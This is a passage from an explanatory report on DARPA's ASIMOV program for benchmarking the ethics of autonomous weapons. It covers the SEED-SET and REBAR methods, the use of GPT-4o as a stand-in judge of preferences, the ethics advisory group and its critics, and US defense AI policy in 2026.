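"Prefer" means opposite things in these studies. In the grid study, GPT-4o looked for designs that would serve people well, while in the other two it looked for problems. The fire prompt defined a more difficult scenario as one with more damage. Only the search for problems closely resembles what ASIMOV needs. The grid study is closer to ordinary design, because each scenario is a decision about where to put the equipment, and the search ends with good decisions rather than failures. A tester could look for bad decisions by reversing the criterion.

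The researchers compared SEED-SET with random sampling, with a single model that predicts preferences directly from scenarios, and with two methods that learn a boundary between preferred and rejected scenarios. They ran each experiment with five random seeds. SEED-SET scored highest in both main studies. The single model did better than random sampling on a small grid with five connection points but failed on one with 30. This supports SEED-SET's use of two models, because predicting a preference from a few outcomes is easier than from 40 design variables. In the fire study, removing the preference term from the selection rule reduced performance more than removing both exploration terms, and the full rule worked best.

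Parashar and colleagues report up to twice as many optimal test cases as the baselines and 1.25 times the coverage. *How do you test if an autonomous system is ethical?*, the team's plain-language guide to the method, defines an optimal test case as one in the top tenth by preference score. Coverage here means how widely the tests spread over the possible scenarios. DARPA's Coverage metric is a different measure, so the 1.25 figure can't be compared with the 80% target.

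The preference score also needs care, because the researchers had no record of what any stakeholder wanted and graded the methods with formulas they had written by hand. For the grid, the formula was the score for serving underserved areas minus half the cost. GPT-4o had a slightly different instruction, which was to choose the option with better service unless the two service scores were within 0.5 of each other, and in that case to choose the cheaper one. The formula and the instruction can therefore favor different designs. If one design scores 3 for service and costs 4, and another scores 2 and costs 1, GPT-4o should choose the first, but the formula favors the second by 1.5 to 1.

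The researchers checked for this by having GPT-4o compare many pairs of designs and ranking the results with a rating system from video games. The trends roughly matched those from the formula on both grids, so the mismatch probably did not decide the outcome. The comparison with one baseline is less clear. That method needs a preference formula, and the researchers gave it the same one they used for grading. They found that it optimized quickly with one of its settings at zero, but the published results use 0.3, where it did poorly. Setting it to zero might not be a fair test either, since real stakeholders do not have such a formula.

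### Can a language model stand in for people?

The team used a language model because people get tired and inconsistent after judging hundreds or thousands of scenarios, Parashar explained in MIT News' *Evaluating the ethics of autonomous systems*. In the fire study, the team tried different models, prompts and levels of randomness, and the average preference score stayed between 5.2 and 5.4.

That is good evidence that the results do not depend on the exact wording, but weak evidence that a language model can replace human judgment. The grid instruction is so precise that a programmer could write it in a few lines of code, which left GPT-4o little to judge. In a harder task, the team asked the model to find a fair compromise among policymakers, utility operators, community advocates and market operators. When the researchers dropped cost from the utility operators' list of concerns, the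 search moved toward more expensive designs that gave underserved areas better service. No people took part, so it is unknown whether the four groups would have accepted the model's compromise.

The test that came closest to checking the model against people used survey data on travel between Sydney and Melbourne, though choosing between a plane and a train involves little moral judgment. The researchers showed the model the details of 12 travelers and asked which of two new profiles was more likely to fly. The profiles it chose resembled real air travelers in travel time and party size, but their average wait was 87 minutes, compared with 47 in the data, and their average income was about 50% too high. The researchers attributed the differences to their simulator.

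*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) cites an experiment in which the average moral ratings of models and people were almost perfectly correlated, but the models' ratings differed from the human averages on most scenarios and fell in a much narrower range. A narrow range would be a problem for ASIMOV, which needs to separate hard cases from very hard ones. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that irrelevant details can also change a model's moral judgments by more than 30%. SEED-SET avoids much of this risk by showing the model mostly numbers, but a test that described military scenarios in prose would not.

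People are also an imperfect standard, because their moral preferences can change. For *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked participants which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, participants changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time. SEED-SET assumes that a stakeholder's preferences stay fixed, apart from random noise. If someone's views shifted partway through testing, the model would keep learning from answers that the person no longer agreed with.

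The inconsistency might be useful, though, because Boerstler and colleagues found that people changed their answers more often when they considered the decision difficult. A tester could therefore look for ethically difficult scenarios by checking where people change their answers, but would lose that information by replacing people with a more consistent language model. SEED-SET can use human judges without changes to the rest of the method, so a team could let the language model do most of the search and ask people about the closest decisions. MIT News reported that the researchers still need a user study to find out whether the scenarios help with real decisions.

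### Whose ethics?

REBAR starts from the Defense Department's principles and applies the same standard to every drone. SEED-SET's standard comes from whichever stakeholder is using it, and Parashar and colleagues do not claim that any particular criterion is correct.

A fixed standard suits a readiness level better. Two manufacturers can compare scores only if the tester applied the same rules to both, and a military lawyer can trace a REBAR score back to a principle the department has adopted. But the principles are too general to determine the details. The word "responsible" does not specify how close a bystander has to be before a drone should hold off, or how much harder fog makes a test than rain. Kitware's team had to make those choices, so REBAR contains its own preferences, which are harder to see because they are spread over a large table of attributes and ratings.

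SEED-SET makes the preferences explicit and easy to change. That suits a power grid, where a community advocate and a budget office can legitimately want different things, but it suits a weapon less well. A commander who cared only about destroying targets could write a criterion to match, and SEED-SET would search just as efficiently for scenarios that met it. The method has no equivalent of Lockheed Martin's score of 0, which rules out an illegal attack. A tester could write the laws of war into the criterion, but that would bring back a fixed standard.

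The methods could be used together. Under the SEED-SET guide, people judge whether a system is ethical, and the method produces no ARL. But SEED-SET could find the configurations in which a drone is most likely to endanger bystanders, and REBAR could then score the drone in them. This would be a harder test than 215 configurations drawn from a list, although a score from cases chosen to be hard would not represent how the drone usually behaves.

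Both methods require someone to list in advance what to measure. Fan told MIT News that ordinary safeguards "can only prevent the things we can imagine happening" and that the team wanted to discover "unknown unknowns". SEED-SET can find unexpected combinations of circumstances, but it relies on a complete list of the outcomes that matter. The fire study measured damage from chemicals, damage from fire and the risk of spread, but not injuries, so the search had no direct way to find a layout in which the drone's decisions would leave people hurt.

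## Who reviews the work: the ethics advisory group and its critics

An outside reviewer might have asked why the fire study did not measure injuries. DARPA planned for reviewers of that kind in its 2024 solicitation, which described an independent group to advise on the program's ethical, legal and societal implications (ELSI). The group had four tasks:

- help define what the benchmarks should cover, and judge the ethics of the simulated scenes "from an inherently human point of view"
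- advise the teams on ethics as they develop their benchmarks and test software
- comment on how the teams break down military operational values
- review how ethically the software performed in each round of tests

These tasks are broad enough to include REBAR's difficulty ratings and SEED-SET's use of a language model as a judge, but it is unclear whether the group has reviewed either.

DARPA planned to hire the group separately from the seven teams and have a contractor lead it. It wanted members to bring "a diversity of thought outside military operational values", which is useful because the benchmarks come from military doctrine and rules of engagement. But DARPA committed only to "review" the group's input, and the solicitation gives the group no veto over benchmarks, scenarios or which teams continue.

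The ELSI group comes closest to formal power over Compactness, the metric for how far a team can cut its benchmark's inputs. In one table of the solicitation, DARPA wrote that the formula would be "agreed upon with DARPA, ELSI and Operators". That would let the group object if a team tried to drop an observable for something rare but serious, such as perfidy. Elsewhere, DARPA left the target to the teams and military testers and did not mention the group.

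DARPA also did not intend to set up a federal advisory committee for ASIMOV. US law generally requires such committees to have a balanced membership and to open their meetings and records to the public. Groups run by contractors usually don't have to meet these requirements.

Two other groups review the work, and they have different jobs:

| Group | Members | Role |
|---|---|---|
| ELSI group | Advisers with varied expertise, led by a contractor | Advises DARPA and the teams on ethics, law and effects on society |
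| Government verification team | DARPA, military testers, simulation specialists and the armed services | Scores the benchmarks on DARPA's metrics |
| Technical community panel | Technical people from the open-source community | Tries out early versions of the benchmarks and comments on them |

The verification team has the most influence, because its scores help DARPA decide whether to keep funding a team. It can also run its own scenarios and software through a benchmark, which is a harder test than the cases a team picks for itself. It is independent of the teams but not of DARPA. The technical panel is not fully separate from the verification team, since DARPA expected "a large fraction" of that team to join the panel. Of the three groups, only the ELSI group is responsible for judging whether the idea of ethics behind a benchmark is sound.

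### Public work and private advice

In December 2024, DARPA called the ELSI group "robust" and said it was already guiding the program. However, no public source seems to name the contractor or any members, or to describe a meeting or a recommendation. DARPA still writes on its program page that ASIMOV "will include" such a group, probably because nobody has updated the page. The group may well meet regularly in private, but outsiders cannot check whether its members have ties to the teams or whether anyone has followed their advice.

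DARPA has worked with such advisers before. Its *Taking a deeper dive into ELSI implications of new technologies and capabilities* (2024) describes three earlier programs, including the gene-editing program Safe Genes, in which medical, scientific, legal and ethics experts helped researchers identify and reduce possible problems.

The lack of information about the group fits poorly with DARPA's promise that the work would be public and its intention to open the resulting tools "to the world". The solicitation was more restrictive than that promise, as DARPA expected to require teams to ask permission before publishing any results because the research might reveal how military systems perform. It also applied the Defense Department's rules for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. A university subcontractor could face fewer restrictions if DARPA classed its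 part as fundamental research.

The two policies are compatible as long as DARPA grants permission, and the papers on REBAR and SEED-SET show that teams can publish. There is no sign that DARPA has blocked a paper. But because teams need permission, it is hard to tell why a team has published nothing. It may have failed, may still be working, or may have results that DARPA does not want to release.

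Complete openness would have a drawback too, because a manufacturer that knew all 135 of REBAR's observables could tune a drone to satisfy those and neglect everything else. Chateigner (2026), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, argues that developers can game the evaluation of military AI, and proposes audits with undisclosed benchmarks. One compromise is to publish the method but keep the test scenarios secret. ASIMOV's simulators should make that fairly easy, since a tester can generate new variants for each manufacturer. Chateigner also wants named people to be accountable for each system, and secret scenarios would not prevent that.

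### What the philosophers objected to

The New Republic interviewed several critics when work on ASIMOV was just beginning, so the critics were responding to the plan rather than to results. Two of them had applied for the contract and lost.

One of the two, a philosopher on a rejected team, said that DARPA paying Raytheon to work out the ethics of weapons Raytheon would make was like a headline from the satirical newspaper The Onion. Peter Asaro, a philosopher at the New School and vice chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, had not applied. Asked whether he worried that contractors might set the ethical terms for their own weapons, he replied, "I mean, they do anyway."

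The complaint applies to at least three of the seven teams, since Lockheed Martin, RTX and Saab all make weapons. Government scoring is only a partial safeguard, because a team that supplied lenient "correct" answers could still do well on Coverage and Repeatability. The government team could object, but an ELSI group should catch this kind of problem, so it is more important to know who is in the group.

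Asaro's own objection was that ethics "isn't quantitative". Software can practice a task billions of times, but people develop moral character over a lifetime, partly by learning from bad decisions. This is a better argument against building an ethical machine than against testing a weapon. A tester can count how often a drone fires near bystanders, just as a driving examiner can record whether someone stops for pedestrians without measuring how much the driver cares about them. Asaro's objection is stronger where values conflict, as in judgments of proportionality.

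Another applicant told The New Republic that, in theory, AI could follow the law of armed conflict far better than people do. If so, the military would need a way to tell which systems follow that law, and this is a reason to attempt a benchmark.

Rebecca Crootof, who was DARPA's first ELSI visiting scholar according to Lawfare, argues from inside the agency that it would be useful to learn whether a computer can capture ethics. Her case for the program does not depend on the attempt succeeding, but a negative answer would be hard to recognize. If one team misses its targets, its benchmark may simply be bad, but if seven teams with different methods all fail on the same kind of case, such as proportionality, that would be much better evidence that the problem lies in ethics itself.

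A former DARPA director estimated that 85% to 90% of the agency's projects fail, The New Republic reported. T. J. Klausutis, the program manager, called ASIMOV "wildly aspirational" and said it might not achieve all its goals, but expected it to at least help the field reach consensus and build essential benchmarks.

Jeremy Davis, a philosopher at the University of Georgia who had also applied, feared that soldiers using the weapons would excuse a killing by saying that "the computer told me to". Davis also thought that too few people were paying attention to the data used as evidence in such systems. ASIMOV can help with the second concern. DARPA wanted to know how a system performs when its initial assumptions are wrong, so a tester could give a drone a false intelligence report and check whether it detects the error.

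The program does less about operators deferring to a weapon, since it scores the weapon and not the soldier. A good score could make the problem worse, because an operator who knows that a drone is rated "Responsible ARL8" may check its decisions less carefully, including in situations unlike those in the test. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) draws a related distinction between traceability and accountability. Records from a test port may show which rule a drone broke, but they do not settle who should be held responsible.

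### Is legal compliance the wrong question?

In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), Elke Schwarz makes a broader criticism of military AI. Schwarz argues that efforts to put "responsible AI" into practice mostly concern compliance with international humanitarian law and other legal requirements, and that "not all that is lawful is necessarily ethical". In this view, responsibility is a relationship between people, in which those affected by an attack count as human beings and not as data points. Schwarz would ask whether current actions are likely to lead to a more violent future, rather than how to make weapons comply with the law.

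The first part of this argument applies only partly to ASIMOV, because DARPA asked for ethical standards as well as legal ones, and Lockheed Martin's team gives separate credit for conduct beyond what the law requires.

The second part is harder to answer. DARPA wrote in its solicitation that quantitative standards would be "critical to wider acceptance of autonomy", and compared them to the standards that came before the widespread use of Bluetooth and Wi-Fi. If the benchmarks work, militaries may use autonomous weapons more, and total harm to civilians could rise even if each attack harmed fewer of them. For example, if a weapon halved civilian deaths per attack but commanders ordered three times as many attacks, more civilians would die.

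No ASIMOV metric would detect this, because each test starts after a commander has decided to use the weapon. The ELSI group could raise the issue under "societal implications", but its four tasks all concern benchmarks and tests. However, militaries are adopting these weapons anyway, and a credible test might keep some of the worst ones out of use. Whether ASIMOV would reduce violence therefore depends on whether commanders treat a low score as a reason not to deploy a weapon, which DARPA cannot decide for them.

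### What became of the second phase

DARPA does not appear to have announced whether it funded Phase II or which teams continued. If the contracts started around the time of the December 2024 announcement, Phase I ended around December 2025, and Phase II, if funded, would be ending about now.

The evidence for a second phase is indirect. ASU News called the contract for UNSW and Arizona State "multiyear", but DARPA had told all applicants to price Phase II as an option, which the agency might never use. SEED-SET and REBAR came out in March and May 2026. They could be work from a second phase, or work from the first that took a few months to write up and clear for publication.

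DARPA's budget request for fiscal 2026 shows that the agency at least planned to continue the program. HigherGov's *DARPA Advanced Technology Development*, which summarizes the request, lists ethical benchmarks for autonomous military systems under a project called Advanced Systems. Forecast International's *DARPA’s Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization* (2026) also lists autonomy readiness levels as part of that project. DARPA requested $445.3 million for the whole project, which includes submarine propulsion and defenses against cruise missiles, and neither source gives a figure for ASIMOV. The request dates from June 2025, before the first phase would have produced its final results, so it doesn't show what DARPA decided after seeing them. It is unclear whether the fiscal 2027 request includes the program.

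### The five principles after January 2026

Every team's benchmark was supposed to start from the department's five principles for responsible AI, but the department's position on them is now uncertain. The Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy on January 9 in which Secretary Pete Hegseth, in a section on "responsible AI", promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". The strategy bars models with ideological "tuning" and requires contracts for AI services to allow "any lawful use". Hegseth also ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy, which neither names the five principles nor rescinds them.

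Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted that the strategy also formally keeps the department's preference for human control, but warned that commanders might interpret it differently or ignore it. The contract rule has already caused a dispute with Anthropic, an AI company that refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with "unprecedented coercive actions", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

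"Equitable" is probably the principle most at risk. "Gone are the days of equitable AI," Hegseth said in a speech three days after issuing the strategy, according to techdatorom's *Hegseth vows to purge woke influences from military AI development* (2026). Hegseth was attacking diversity programs, whereas DARPA's example for this principle was minimizing unintended bias. Bias in DARPA's sense can also make a weapon worse, as when a vision system mistakes farmers for fighters more often in one region than in another.

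The benchmarks would still have some use without the principles, because many of the observables come from the law of war and rules of engagement, which still apply. A team could put those observables under new headings. The parts of the benchmarks that go beyond the law would be harder to justify to a department that puts so much emphasis on lawful use.

The strategy's provisions on testing may matter more than those on the principles. Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department must remove obstacles, and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement not set by statute, so it could presumably waive a minimum ARL even if the department made one part of its policy.

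The main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, may also change. Tan reported that in June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to review and update it within 90 days, which put the deadline in early September. It is unclear whether the department has issued a new version.

Congress has pushed for more oversight. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reports that the fiscal 2026 defense act requires a steering committee of senior Pentagon officials to develop policy on evaluating AI. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a later Senate bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the department to share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. The Barrier Removal Board could not waive those rules if they became law.
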